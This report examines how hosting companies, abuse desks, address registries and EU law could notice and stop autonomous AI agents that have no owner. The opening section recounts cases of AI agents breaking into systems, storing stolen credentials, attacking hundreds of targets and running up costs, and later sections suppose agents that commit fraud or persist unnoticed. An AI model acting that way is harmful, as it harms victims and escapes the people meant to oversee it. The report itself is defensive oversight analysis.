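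The agents also kept stolen credentials and other files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI identified the account on 20 July, and Hugging Face's investigation had also found it. OpenAI's description of the episode does not indicate that Organization 1 had noticed the files.

### An attack that outsiders happened to see

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its analysis of another campaign. A Chinese-speaking operator had sent an agent one instruction through Telegram and left it to choose targets and attack them. The agent tried more than 460 targets and broke into none of them on its own, according to the summary in *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) by RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin. The operator broke into three other targets by hand.

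Unit 42 could follow the agent closely because the agent had left its working folder open to the internet. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of the operator's requests, and the company eventually disabled a linked account, but the attacks ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Texas summary mentions no action by whoever hosted the agent.

Fortune (2026) describes a case in which the agents' owner knew of an attack before outsiders did. A swarm of OpenAI's agents targeted a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff and did not say when it learned of the attack.

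| Case | First known to notice | Signal | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | The team training the agent | Firewall alert | Unclear |
| DN42, the agent's presence | Volunteers on the network | The agent introduced itself | At once |
| DN42, the spending | The operator | Credit card charges | About a day |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | AI sorting of security records | Within about two days |
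| Modal customer's program | Hugging Face | Traces found while stopping the break-in | Within about four days |
| Unit 42 campaign | Outside researchers | The agent's exposed files | Unclear |
| German wiki | OpenAI employees | Unclear | Weeks before it became public |

No hosting company appears in the second column. The sample is small and lopsided, though. A provider that suspended a misbehaving agent on its first day would have little reason to announce it, and journalists would have little to write about. The cases show that agents can do a lot on rented or borrowed machines before any host is known to have reacted, but not how often hosts react.

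### When nobody reads the alert

In these cases, warnings most often went to the customer. ROME's firewall, OpenAI's monitoring and the DN42 operator's credit card all alerted somebody who could switch the agent off. If nobody owned the agent, a warning to the customer would reach an abandoned mailbox or the agent itself.

Payments are different because they can fail without anybody reading anything. If the DN42 operator had died on the first evening, the charges would have continued until the card company refused one. AWS would then have had an unpaid bill, and providers do suspend customers who don't pay. This limit is crude because it depends on the card's credit line, and thousands of dollars can go through first. It also doesn't stop an agent that earns enough to cover its costs, as the quiet agent does. Of all the signals in these cases, a failed payment is the only one the quiet agent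 could produce.

Outside researchers can also find an agent without an owner's help, but the ones who did were lucky. The DN42 volunteers came across an agent that announced itself, and Unit 42 found one that had published its own files. The company that runs an agent's model may also notice misuse, as OpenAI did with the attacker in Unit 42's case, but it can cut off only an agent that depends on its model.

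A provider's own detection also works when an agent has no owner, as long as the provider acts on alarms itself. AWS does this with Sonaris, which is the best prospect for stopping the scanning agent before anyone complains. The fraud agent is less likely to be caught this way. None of the shared hosts that Canali and colleagues tested flagged even a direct copy of Bank of America's login page before the researchers complained.

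That leaves the victims to notice the misuse. Hugging Face found and removed its intruder without any help from the owner, which is encouraging, but it is a technology company with security staff and AI tools to search its records. Most people the fraud agent cheated would have neither. Hugging Face could also lock the agents out of only its own systems. Agents in OpenAI's tests were still breaking into OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July, and stopped because OpenAI began shutting the tests down the next day. If those agents had had no owner, Hugging Face would have had to work out which companies' machines they were running on and persuade those companies to act.

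## How complaints reach a provider and whose complaints count

Suppose the scanning agent makes thousands of failed login attempts on a small accounting firm's server, all from one internet address, and the firm notices them. Its technician knows the address, the times and the usernames tried, but not who rents the machine or which company runs it.

### From an address to a company

Five regional registries hand out blocks of internet addresses and keep public records of who holds them. Anyone can search these records with WHOIS, a text-only lookup, or its successor RDAP, which returns answers that programs can read. Each record should include an email address for complaints. RIPE, the community that sets the rules for Europe and the Middle East, requires holders to publish this address and the registry to check it at least once a year (RIPE, 2018). APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, checks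 every six months.

The checks test only whether the mailbox accepts mail, and many holders fail even that. On 17 August 2026, 2,359 of APNIC's 10,815 active accounts (21.8%) had no validated complaints mailbox, according to APNIC's assessment of Kwan's *prop-172*, a proposal to change its rules. Some of them were probably partway through a check. If a holder hasn't responded after 30 days, APNIC restricts its access to its online account, but its network keeps running.

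A validated mailbox may also belong to the wrong organisation. *The Abuse Contact for an IP Address Is Often Nobody's Job*, by Ipregistry, which sells address data, describes RDAP lookups of 260 addresses drawn at random from APNIC's records in August 2026. Addresses in large blocks were more likely to be drawn. For 145 addresses, RDAP returned the network operator's own abuse contact. For 90, it returned the contact for a national registry, such as Korea's, which can't disconnect anybody. The other 25 had an empty abuse contact entry or none at all. The sample included home and mobile connections, so hosting companies may do better.

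The fraud agent's victim needs an extra step to reach the provider, because they start with a website's name and must first find the address behind it.

### Mailboxes and web forms

If the lookup fails, the technician can guess that the address is abuse@ followed by the company's domain name. *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997) made this the standard address for complaints about "inappropriate public behaviour", a category broad enough to cover almost any problem, including an agent with no owner.

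The message may still not reach a person. In June 2018 abuse.ch, a project that tracks malware, began sending automatic reports to network owners. Its *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018) describes the replies. Many reports bounced because the mailbox didn't exist, and others because it was full. Some providers' spam filters on the abuse mailbox rejected reports because they contained the malicious link that abuse.ch was reporting. One provider accepted mail only from its own customers.

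Others sent the reporter to a web form. A form asks for the right details, which helps someone who has never written a report before, but it is useless to a program that sends hundreds of reports a day. According to Ipregistry, a proposal of August 2026 would stop APNIC's members from offering a web form as their only channel.

Bijmans and colleagues studied the seized records of a Dutch host that had built its own takedown website. When CyberTip, a Canadian child-protection hotline, emailed the host, its mail system sent automatic replies asking CyberTip to use the site instead. The host sent more than 38,000 of these replies, and CyberTip kept emailing. Crocker had warned of "duelling mail robots" in 1997.

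### Resellers and companies in front of the host

If the scanning agent rents from a reseller, the registry may list only the larger provider. That provider has to pass the report to the reseller, which has to act on it or pass it on again. One reseller told the Dutch host that "we can't control every client" and that it hadn't noticed the recent reports.

Yu and Kwan's *prop-171* would require whoever holds a block of addresses to make sure that complaints can get from the published contact to the party able to deal with them. APNIC's staff replied that current rules make the holder responsible for a working contact, but not for what happens to a report afterwards. APNIC reports that the proposal failed to reach consensus at the September 2026 meeting and went back to the mailing list.

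Complaints about a website can also go to Cloudflare instead of the company that hosts it. Cloudflare's customers put it in front of their websites to speed them up and protect them from attack. Visitors connect to Cloudflare's machines, which fetch pages from the real server, so anyone who looks up the site's address finds Cloudflare. Cloudflare can stop relaying the site but can't switch off the server behind it.

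Cloudflare forwards complaints to the host. The Dutch company received more than 30,000 copyright complaints this way and kept a mail folder named "Ignore - Cloudflare". It did respond when the original complaint came from BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy group that it feared. Complaints about the fraud agent's website could also go through Cloudflare, but complaints about the scanning agent normally wouldn't, because its outgoing connections carry its own server's address.

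From 2015, the Dutch host also made customers who streamed copyrighted material put a complaints tool on their own sites, and later complaints went straight to those customers. If a provider did this with an ownerless agent, the agent would handle complaints about itself.

### What a usable report contains

An abuse desk needs enough detail to identify the customer and check the claim. XARF (formerly X-ARF) is a standard layout for abuse reports that travels by email, with one part written for people and another for programs. A sample spam report on an older page of the XARF project contains:

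- the reporter's organisation, with a named contact, an email address and a phone number
- the type of abuse
- the date and time, to the second
- the internet address and port that the traffic came from, and those it went to
- a copy of the spam message

The time in a report matters because providers reassign addresses, and the port matters because several customers can share an address. Few reports fail for lack of these details. Bijmans and colleagues found one of the Dutch host's addresses in 87% of the reports it received and could match 99.7% of those reports to a customer, though some of those customers were resellers.

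The accounting firm's technician could supply all of this by copying a few lines from the server's log. A victim of the fraud agent would more likely have the shop's web address, the messages, and a record of paying for something that never arrived. That may be good evidence of fraud, but a person has to read and judge it, whereas a program can process a log line.

XARF's maintainers retired version 3 in June 2026 in favour of version 4. In 2018, abuse.ch had seen very few hosting companies that could read the format.

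### Organisations that report in bulk

The Dutch host's 1.3 million reports came from only 9,594 senders. Many were programs that automatically send a complaint after a failed login, and others were organisations that look for misuse full time. Some of these organisations are trusted notifiers, whose reports a provider handles first or acts on with little checking. Some publish abuse feeds, which are regularly updated lists of addresses involved in misuse that other companies use to block traffic.

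| Organisation | What it collects | How it checks | How it reaches providers | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | Addresses that send spam, scan for weaknesses or control botnets | Staff review evidence such as mail sent to decoy addresses | Notifies the holder when it lists an address | Mail systems refuse listed addresses; it can list a whole network |
| abuse.ch (URLhaus) | Links that deliver malware, sent in by volunteers | Tests whether a link is still live | Automatic emails and a free feed | Passes links to blocklists; publishes each provider's reaction time |
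| Netcraft | Fake login pages and fake shops | Vets each case before reporting it | Detailed individual reports | Goes on checking until the page is gone |
| Shadowserver | Addresses of hijacked machines | Logs machines that call in to servers it controls | Free reports to network owners and national teams | None of its own |
| National response teams | Attacks and infections in their own country | Depends on the source of the data | Direct contact with network owners | Official standing |
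| Child-protection hotlines | Sexual images of children, often reported by the public | Trained staff view the material | Reports to the host or its takedown site | Criminal law and the police |

Most of these organisations can't make a provider do anything, so their influence depends on what happens to a provider that ignores them. Spamhaus can apply the most direct pressure. On Christmas Day 2011 the Dutch host complained to a customer that Spamhaus had first listed that customer's addresses, "and we didn't care". Spamhaus then listed some larger blocks of addresses and finally every address the host had, and thousands of its other customers could no longer send email. The method works because it hurts customers who have done nothing wrong, and they complain to the provider. A company that supplies a host's connection to the rest of the internet can apply similar pressure. The Dutch host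 wrote to customers 93 times over complaints forwarded by its supplier Level 3, possibly because it feared being cut off.

Hotlines have police backing. Law enforcement forced a Dutch host to shut down one customer's image-hosting site after four years of complaints about it.

Netcraft's experience with the same host suggests that a complainant's good reputation doesn't carry over to every kind of complaint. The host passed on most of Netcraft's reports of fake login pages, but it also had a folder named "Ignore - Netcraft fakeshop" containing 2,653 messages. If other hosts do the same, the fraud agent would be safer running a shop that never ships anything than imitating a bank.

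How far a provider can rely on a feed depends on how its publisher gathers the data. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016) compares two methods in assessing a Dutch clearinghouse that passes data on infected machines to internet providers. Spam traps, decoy mailboxes that should never receive mail, catch many kinds of spammer but also some innocent senders. A sinkhole is a server at an address that hijacked machines contact for orders. Researchers take over the address and log every machine that contacts it. A sinkhole logs almost no machines by mistake, but it covers only one botnet. A sinkhole for ownerless agents would need an address that they all contact and that other software doesn't. The most likely candidate is an AI model company's address, but agents with owners contact it too.

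Van Eeten and colleagues also describe Conficker, a botnet of several million machines that nobody had used for any large attack. They thought internet providers might have less reason to clean up Conficker infections than infections that sent spam. Providers may likewise have less reason to remove a quiet agent, which, unlike Conficker, doesn't appear in a feed.

### What EU law requires of hosting companies

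In the European Union, a complaint can also have legal force under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The act has applied in full since February 2024 and covers hosts outside the EU that serve customers there.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that a customer stores, as long as the host doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access, or it loses this protection (Article 6). Hosts can't be given a general duty to monitor what they store (Article 8), but they can look for illegal material voluntarily without losing their protection (Article 7). So for most hosts the legal duty to act begins with a report.

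Article 16 requires every host, however small, to let anyone report illegal content electronically. A full notice explains why the material is illegal, gives its exact location, includes the sender's name and email address, and states that the sender believes the notice is accurate. A sender reporting child sexual abuse can stay anonymous. If a careful host could tell from the notice that the material is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the host is treated as knowing about it and risks liability. The host must also tell the sender what it decided.

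The fraud agent's shop fits this scheme well. The scanning agent fits less neatly, because its offence is the traffic it sends out from the server, although the program itself is stored there. The rule doesn't help with the quiet agent, because a notice that an agent has no owner doesn't report anything illegal unless some other law forbids running one.

A host that removes material or suspends an account must give the customer a statement of reasons if it has an electronic address for them (Article 17). It must send the statement by the time the restriction starts but need not wait for an answer, so it can suspend an ownerless agent that doesn't reply. Under Article 18, a host that suspects a crime threatening somebody's life or safety must inform the police or the courts. The board of national regulators has adopted good practices for such reports, according to the European Commission's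 *European Board for Digital Services adopts good practices*.

The Act also creates "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise, independence and accuracy. Article 22 requires only online platforms to give their notices priority, though Bijmans and colleagues mention the rule without saying whom it binds. Online platforms are hosts that also spread customers' information to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 19 exempts small platforms, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and turnover of no more than €10 million, unless they have a very large audience. According to the Act's preamble, cloud and web-hosting companies are not platforms when they merely provide the infrastructure for somebody else's site or application. A company that only rents out servers must process a trusted flagger's notice under Article 16 but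 doesn't have to handle it before others, so any priority it gives Spamhaus or a hotline is voluntary.

Cloudflare's relay service may have even lighter duties. The preamble lists such relays as caching services when a company provides nothing else, and Article 16 applies only to hosts.

The prominent enforcement cases under the EU's Digital Services Act in 2026 concerned large platforms. The European Commission supervises platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and national authorities enforce the rules for smaller services (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In July the Commission fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million over unsafe and counterfeit goods (The Munich Eye, *EU Imposes Record Fine on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations*), and in August it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services it supervises.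 *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, concentrates on children's safety and addictive design. None of this concerns renting out servers. National authorities may be pressing ordinary hosts with less publicity, but the news in 2026 gave hosts little reason to think regulators were watching them.

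*When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes three judgments in eight months in which the EU's highest court limited hosts' protection from liability. In one, *Russmedia*, the court held that hosts can't use this protection to escape their duties under data-protection law. The analysis is mainly about platforms, and it is unclear how much the rulings will change for a company that rents out bare servers.

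### Categories of harm and missing owners

The reporting system described so far sorts complaints by the harm done. *xarf-rs 0.1.1*, a software library containing the XARF version 4 definitions, lists 32 types of report in seven groups. Complaints about the scanning agent could fall under port scanning, vulnerability scanning, login attacks or spam, and complaints about the fraud agent under fraud or phishing.

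None of XARF's 32 complaint types describes an agent without an owner. The nearest by name are "suspicious registration" and "compromised server". "Compromised server" suggests an intruder on somebody else's machine, which would be wrong if the agent had rented its own. XARF also has no "other" type, although the older email format it builds on does. A reporter could still describe the problem in an ordinary email to the provider's abuse@ address.

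The definition of abuse in Kwan's proposal to APNIC follows the same pattern. As APNIC (2026) summarises it, the definition covers malware, botnet controllers, flooding attacks, interference with internet routing, phishing, fraud and similar harms. The September meeting didn't put the proposal to a consensus call. The organisations in the table also record harms, because people outside a server can see a spam message or a fake login page but can't see that an owner is absent.

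Unanswered messages are the easiest evidence to collect that nobody is responsible for an agent, but plenty of owners ignore email from strangers. The agent's own statement is also weak evidence, since it may be mistaken about its situation or have instructions to say something else. A company register is better because it can show that the firm named on a website dissolved last year, and the provider can then compare that name with the one on the account.

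The best evidence would come from somebody who used to control the agent. A developer could confirm that an agent had escaped and supply logs that tie it to a particular server. A former employee could explain that a project had ended and nobody had closed the account. The liquidator of a bankrupt start-up can usually close the account without filing a complaint.

Outsiders have the least evidence when an account is in a false name. They never see the name, so only the provider can discover that it belongs to nobody.

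## How an abuse desk sorts and investigates complaints

A complaint that reaches the right mailbox joins a queue. Someone at the desk, or a program, checks that the reported IP address belongs to the provider, works out which customer had it at the time, judges whether the claim is believable and decides how soon to deal with it. Most desks receive more complaints than their staff can read closely, so they may never look at the ones they rank low.

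Abuse desks have been short of staff for nearly two decades. *Abuse Desk Common Practices* (2007), a collection of practices from internet and email companies, says that desks "rarely have enough staff" for the thousands of complaints that arrive each day. The industry body that produced it, the Messaging Anti-Abuse Working Group (now M3AAWG), still publishes advice on persuading executives to pay for an abuse desk. It recommends calculating what it would cost the company to do nothing.

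### The M3AAWG priorities

In a guide for hosting and cloud companies, M3AAWG (2015) sorts complaints into five levels of urgency. The last column of the table adds the three test cases.

| Priority | Complaints at this level | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Child exploitation, offensive or harmful content, theft of the company's own data | None |
| High | Botnet controllers (servers that command hijacked machines), flooding attacks, data theft on or from the network | None |
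| Medium | Phishing pages, malware, password guessing | The fraud agent, if it copies a bank's login page; the scanning agent, if it guesses passwords |
| Low | Spam and sites advertised by spam | The scanning agent's spam |
| Very low | Port scanning, defaced web pages, spam in blog comments | The scanning agent's probing |
| Varies | Copyright and trademarks | None |
| Not listed | | The fraud agent's fake shop or love letters; the quiet agent |

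M3AAWG's priority levels are flexible. A huge spam campaign can outrank a botnet controller whose botnet is dormant, and desks should also consider who sent the report and how badly the provider's reputation would suffer. Priorities can also depend on the law. In 2015 M3AAWG put copyright complaints at high or medium priority in North America, where American law gave hosts a strong reason to respond, and suggested that they might rank lower in Europe.

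Port scanning was already a lowest-priority complaint in 2007, when most MAAWG members said that it might come before an attack but that their time was better spent on other things. The scanning agent would probably generate more complaints than the other two agents, and many of those complaints would get this lowest priority. The accounting firm's complaint about thousands of failed logins would rank two levels higher, although it concerns the same server. A desk would notice the connection only if it collected the reports in one place, which is partly why M3AAWG recommends a searchable ticketing system.

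M3AAWG's list has no category for ordinary fraud. A desk could file a complaint about a shop that never ships anything under "offensive or harmful content", which the list rates as critical. But M3AAWG doesn't define the phrase and puts it next to child exploitation, so few desks are likely to read it that way. Someone would have to judge where the complaint belongs, and a busy desk may postpone complaints that need such a judgement.

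The closest match for the quiet agent is malicious sign-ups, which M3AAWG lists among the common types of abuse but leaves out of its priority ranking. M3AAWG also calls fraudulent accounts "a special case", in which the desk should skip many of the usual steps and avoid alerting the account holder. This could apply to any of the three agents if its account was in a false name, but someone would first have to discover that. It would not apply to an abandoned agent whose account is in the real name of someone who has lost interest.

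### What the large clouds publish

AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* describe the procedure at the largest cloud provider. The reporter fills in a form or sends an email and gets an automatic confirmation. AWS's Trust & Safety team reviews the report, may ask for more information, and then notifies the customer and works with them to fix the problem. The reporter gets another email when the case is resolved. AWS explains in its *Abuse notice FAQs* that it identifies the customer from several factors, including the internet address in use at the time of the activity.

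AWS gives no target time for handling an abuse report, because investigations vary, and asks people not to send a second report while they wait. Google offers "a prompt response" to reports about its virtual machines but gives no time frame. The published deadlines are for customers. An AWS notice may set a deadline for the customer's reply, and Cloudflare's *Abuse report obligations* ask customers to respond within 24 hours.

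The companies differ in how easy they make it to report in bulk. AWS has no interface for programs to file reports, so a security firm with 500 bad addresses has to email them as a file. Microsoft has such an interface as well as a web form, *Abuse Report*. The form has categories for password guessing and flooding, and an "illegal" category for activity that doesn't match the others, which a victim of the fraud agent's shop might use. Microsoft (2021) also describes a free-text field and a place to attach files, where a reporter could explain that an agent seems to have no owner.

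Providers can add report categories when a new kind of misuse appears. According to Microsoft's *What's New in the MSRC Report Abuse Portal and API* (2024), the company began taking reports of suspicious applications that connect to people's Microsoft accounts because malicious ones had become more common and customers had asked for a way to report them. Adding a category for ownerless agents would be similarly easy, but deciding what evidence a report must contain would be difficult.

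Google has a separate address for reports about a customer's service that is "not currently abusive" but has a security hole. That address is close to what someone would need to report the quiet agent, but having no owner isn't a security hole.

These procedures are designed for a customer who is a person and will log in and fix the problem. AWS says that customers removed the problem themselves in many of its resolved cases. It also offers to mediate between customers and the people who report abuse. If a customer can't or won't act, AWS tries to disable only the resource involved. That helps an honest company with one hacked machine, but if the agent has rented ten servers and only one has drawn complaints, the other nine may keep running. Google Cloud similarly suspends a whole project, its unit for grouping a customer's resources, only as a last resort, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

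The customer also sees the complaint. An AWS notice includes the report and sometimes the log extracts that came with it, and Google may forward everything except the reporter's name and email address. Honest customers need these details to find the fault, but an agent that controls the customer's mailbox would receive them too.

Some people who report abuse doubt that it does much good. In NANOG's *Google Abuse* (2022), a mailing-list discussion among network operators, one member had received thousands of unwanted requests from a Google Cloud machine and couldn't get Google to act. Another replied that reporting such attacks to Google had been "a futile exercise", that the other large providers were much the same, and that it was best to "block and move on". These are two people's experiences, and operators whose reports worked have little reason to post about it. But blocking is a sensible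 response when reports go unanswered, and it leaves the scanning agent free to target everyone else.

### Interviews with 24 hosting firms

Smaller companies publish less, so the best evidence about them comes from interviews. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed one person at each of 24 firms between August 2024 and June 2025, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes. Twelve of the firms sold shared hosting, eight sold virtual servers and four were web agencies, which build and run sites for clients. Nine had at most ten employees and three had more than a thousand.

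The interviews mainly covered vulnerability notifications, which warn that a customer's website has a weakness someone could exploit. Earlier studies had found that only 20% to 30% of these warnings led to a response or a repair, and Stivala and colleagues wanted to know why so few did. The interviews also covered misuse already under way, such as phishing pages and malware, which the firms treated very differently from vulnerabilities.

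Almost all of the firms said they would remove phishing pages, malware, spam operations or illegal material once they had evidence of it. They might take down the offending files, block part of the site or switch off the whole site, and they would tell the customer. This was true of both cheap and expensive services. If the fraud agent put up a copy of a bank's login page and the bank complained, most firms would probably remove the page quickly.

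Few of the firms had a strict written procedure for deciding what to do about a report. Some had step-by-step instructions or an internal wiki, but at most, the person who opened the report decided, following unwritten rules that colleagues broadly shared. One owner trusted the staff to handle security problems well because most of them came from hacker clubs and open-source projects. At larger firms, an abuse department ran the mailbox and rarely involved anyone else, though it might send fraud and copyright complaints to the lawyers. At small firms, a single employee often did everything. How a firm handled a report about something as unfamiliar as an ownerless agent would therefore depend heavily on who read it.

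Except in cases of active misuse, the firms divided responsibility along what one interviewee called "the infrastructure-customer divide". The provider looks after the machines, the network and often the operating system, and the customer is responsible for the software installed on top. One host that sold unmanaged services, which come without staff support, described what the customer gets: "Then you've got a shell [a command line] there. Have fun." Virtual-server firms said they did respond to reports of flooding, port scanning and spam.

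In principle, then, the provider would be responsible for dealing with the scanning agent. But the customer installed the agent's software, so a report only that nobody was in charge of it would be the customer's responsibility, and the desk would most likely forward it to them. Several interviewees said that on unmanaged contracts their legal duty usually went no further than telling the customer. If the customer's mailbox is abandoned, the desk can do everything it believes it must and close the case without anyone having read its message.

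The firms gave two practical reasons for this policy. Their services were too cheap to pay for the time that repairs take, and they had too many tickets. A fraud analyst at one of the largest firms spoke of a "bajillion" tickets a day. Another interviewee, whose unit of about 50 people had hundreds of thousands of customers, thought that examining each customer's particular set-up "would be madness". The third reason was legal, since a provider that changes a customer's site may break it and become responsible for the damage. Some firms asked customers to sign a waiver first. Stivala and colleagues thought hosts were unlikely to hire more staff, because that would raise prices and customers are very sensitive to price.

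The interviewees disagreed about how far to trust outsiders. Police, national response teams and established security firms usually got prompt attention. Interviewees were often suspicious of private individuals, because some send trivial findings and then ask for money. Still, most of the firms familiar with such reports said they judged them by the evidence, and that they looked more closely at a report from an odd-looking email address instead of rejecting it. The accounting firm's technician, who has log lines showing the IP address and times, would have a fair chance of being taken seriously at one of these firms.

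Monitoring did little to make up for missing complaints. Firms that owned their hardware generally watched network activity, memory and other resource use, mainly to keep the service running well. A skilled employee had to decide whether anything unusual was misuse. Two firms relied largely on customers to report problems, and only two said they actively assessed the security of customers' sites. Hacked sites often went unnoticed if they disrupted nothing and used no more resources than expected.

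The owner of one virtual-server company said "our infrastructure does not care about phishing", but also felt a duty to the rest of the internet and did not want the company's machines attacking others. The company's monitoring wasn't meant to catch phishing, but the company acted when it learned of an attack by some other route. An agent that uses the capacity it pays for and attacks nobody would neither trigger the monitoring nor offend the owner's sense of duty.

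Stivala and colleagues interviewed 24 people about their own firms but did not test whether the firms did what the interviewees said. People who agree to an hour's interview may also work for more conscientious companies than average. The study left out dedicated servers and set aside the few remarks about notifications of network problems, so it provides little evidence on scanning complaints.

### Nine years of one host's records

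The Dutch host's records show what the company did, which an interview might not. Dutch fiscal investigators raided it in September 2020 and copied its files, and Bijmans and colleagues later analysed 1,309,540 abuse reports going back to August 2011. For most of that time the company had a bad reputation. Police, security researchers and journalists had called it "bulletproof", a term for hosts that deliberately ignore complaints. Fewer than five people there communicated with clients.

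Bijmans and colleagues sorted the reports by keyword, and the results matched their own judgement in 95 of 100 sampled cases. For each report, they looked for a customer notice about the same address in the following two weeks. When in doubt, they assumed the company had told the customer. Even so, they could link only 34,240 reports, or 2.6%, to a notice. A notice could cover many reports, and one covered 1,575 automatic spam complaints from a single day.

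The 2.6% rate is low partly because about 77% of the reports concerned copyright, mostly pirated films and sports streams, and the company ignored nearly all of those. Without them, the rate is 9.7%.

| Type of complaint | M3AAWG priority | Reports | Share leading to a notice | Median delay before notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse material and other harmful content | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
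| Botnet controllers and flooding attacks | High | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 hours |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34.0 hours |
| Port scanning and comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 hours |
| Copyright and trademarks | Varies | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 hours |
| All, including unclassified | | 1,309,540 | 2.6% | 48.0 hours |

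These percentages count notices sent to customers, not removals. A customer could read a notice and continue as before, or be a reseller who passed it along. One reseller drew more than 18,000 reports about malware, phishing and password guessing and never lost its account. Bijmans and colleagues found only four customers whom the company terminated for abuse, all for flooding attacks. The delays cover only the minority of reports that led to a notice.

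The order in the table roughly follows M3AAWG's, except for spam. M3AAWG gives spam a low priority, but the company was more than twice as likely to act on it as on malware, phishing and password guessing, because of pressure from Spamhaus and its blocklist.

The alarmingly low 45.6% rate for child abuse material, the most serious kind of complaint, is an average over nine years. As the Dutch government put more pressure on hosts, the rate rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020. Much of the rise came through the company's own takedown website, where 94% of reports led to a notice, usually immediately.

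Who sent a complaint mattered as much as what it was about. The next table lists some of the reporters, including a few trusted notifiers, and the share of each one's reports that led to a notice.

| Reporter | Subject | Share leading to a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | Botnet controllers | 84% |
| Spamhaus | Scanning and comment spam | 83% |
| Netcraft | Phishing | 72% |
| Spamhaus | Spam | 60% |
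| PhishLabs, a takedown company | Phishing | 54% |
| Dutch child-protection hotline | Child abuse material | 24% |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline | Child abuse material | 16% |
| NetResult, a copyright takedown company | Pirated material | 0.3% |
| One operator of decoy websites | Comment spam | None of 30,467 reports |

The 8.6% for malware, phishing and password guessing combines reporters with very different results. At least 39% of the reports in that group came from Fail2Ban, which sends complaints automatically after failed logins. Those complaints rarely led to a notice, while Netcraft's usually did. The accounting firm's complaint about failed logins would look a lot like the Fail2Ban messages, even if its technician had written it carefully.

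The company did act against customers whose servers Spamhaus had listed as botnet controllers, suspending them automatically if they didn't fix the problem within six hours. It also noticed flooding attacks on its own, because they showed up in its data-centre monitoring and could slow other customers' connections. In 2012 it slowed one attacker's connection "to protect other clients". This agrees with the interviews, in which performance monitoring caught the misuse that affected performance.

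Scanning bothered the company much less. One customer drew 29,623 complaints in two years, mostly without consequence. In July 2020 the company wrote to a customer whose servers were generating complaints every hour, but it said only that scanning was acceptable if people could opt out and the service had a page introducing itself. The request made some sense, since respectable research scanners follow similar rules. But the case shows that an abuse desk may settle a scanning complaint by asking for changes like these, without asking who is responsible for the scanner.

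Bijmans and colleagues say they are "very reluctant to generalize" from this company. Its percentages probably don't apply to a mainstream host, which presumably answers far more of its mail and would not have kept a reseller with 18,000 complaints. Two patterns probably do apply, because the other sources support them. Desks pay little attention to automatic complaints about scanning, which the industry ranked last in both 2007 and 2015. They also give more weight to complaints from people they know or people who can hurt the company. Stivala and colleagues' interviewees favoured familiar senders, and M3AAWG advises desks to weigh the damage to their own reputation.

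An abuse desk would probably take a Spamhaus listing more seriously than a thousand strangers' complaints about the scanning agent. If an unhappy customer of the fraud agent's shop complains, the desk may reasonably assume it is an ordinary dispute over a late parcel.

### Complaints written by programs

Much of the noise in the Dutch host's mailbox came from simple programs. One system for reporting flooding attacks sent the same message every 15 seconds. Language models could make complaints much easier to write. They could help a fraud victim turn a vague email into a dated account with the shop's address and payment records attached. Stivala and colleagues suggest that researchers could use AI agents to find the right person to write to. But a model can produce a polished, baseless report just as easily, and a desk that used to discard badly written complaints would lose that shortcut.

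Whether more complaints help or harm depends mostly on how easily an abuse desk can check them. A phishing page is easy to check, because somebody can open it. A complaint about network scanning is also fairly easy to check if the provider keeps flow records. But a provider can't use its own records to check a claim that a shop never ships its goods or that an agent has no owner, so more complaints of that kind would only make the queue longer.

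Providers also use automation, though publicly they mostly describe using it to find misuse. Google uses algorithms to identify projects that host malware, and Microsoft uses machine learning to detect abuse of its cloud. A program that read complaints could also help a desk by noticing that forty badly written emails from three countries describe the same shop. The desk would still need a rule about fraud to act on that, and M3AAWG's list doesn't provide one.

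## Whether provider rules forbid a well-behaved agent with no owner

An abuse desk that wants to remove a customer usually starts by looking for the rule the customer has broken. It can find one quickly for the scanning agent and the fraud agent, because providers ban attacks, spam and fraud. The quiet agent translates documents, pays on time and bothers nobody, so any rule it breaks must concern who holds the account.

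Providers put most of their rules in two documents. The acceptable-use policy lists what customers may not do with the service. The customer agreement, which people accept by clicking a button at sign-up, sets the conditions for having an account and lets the provider end it. The documents of AWS and Google Cloud show how this works at two of the largest clouds. Microsoft Azure, DigitalOcean, Hetzner and OVHcloud have their own contracts, and their terms may differ.

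### What customers may not do with a server

AWS (2021) prohibits six kinds of use: illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, promoting violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, breaking into or disrupting computer systems, and sending spam. A well-behaved agent does none of these. The list, last updated in July 2021, doesn't mention AI agents or set any requirements about who the customer is.

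A later sentence in the policy comes closer to forbidding an agent with no owner. When AWS decides whether a customer has violated the policy, it may consider the customer's "ability and willingness to comply", including any processes the customer has for preventing prohibited activity. An account with no owner has no such processes, unless the agent's own instructions count. But AWS applies this test only when it already suspects one of the six violations, so the test could count against the scanning agent but would never come up for the quiet one.

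Google Cloud's policy is longer and names phishing, pyramid schemes and viruses, but its general rules also concern conduct. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's main contract also forbids customers to mine cryptocurrency without Google's written approval, though mining is legal in most countries. So a provider that didn't want ownerless agents could ban them without first showing that they do harm.

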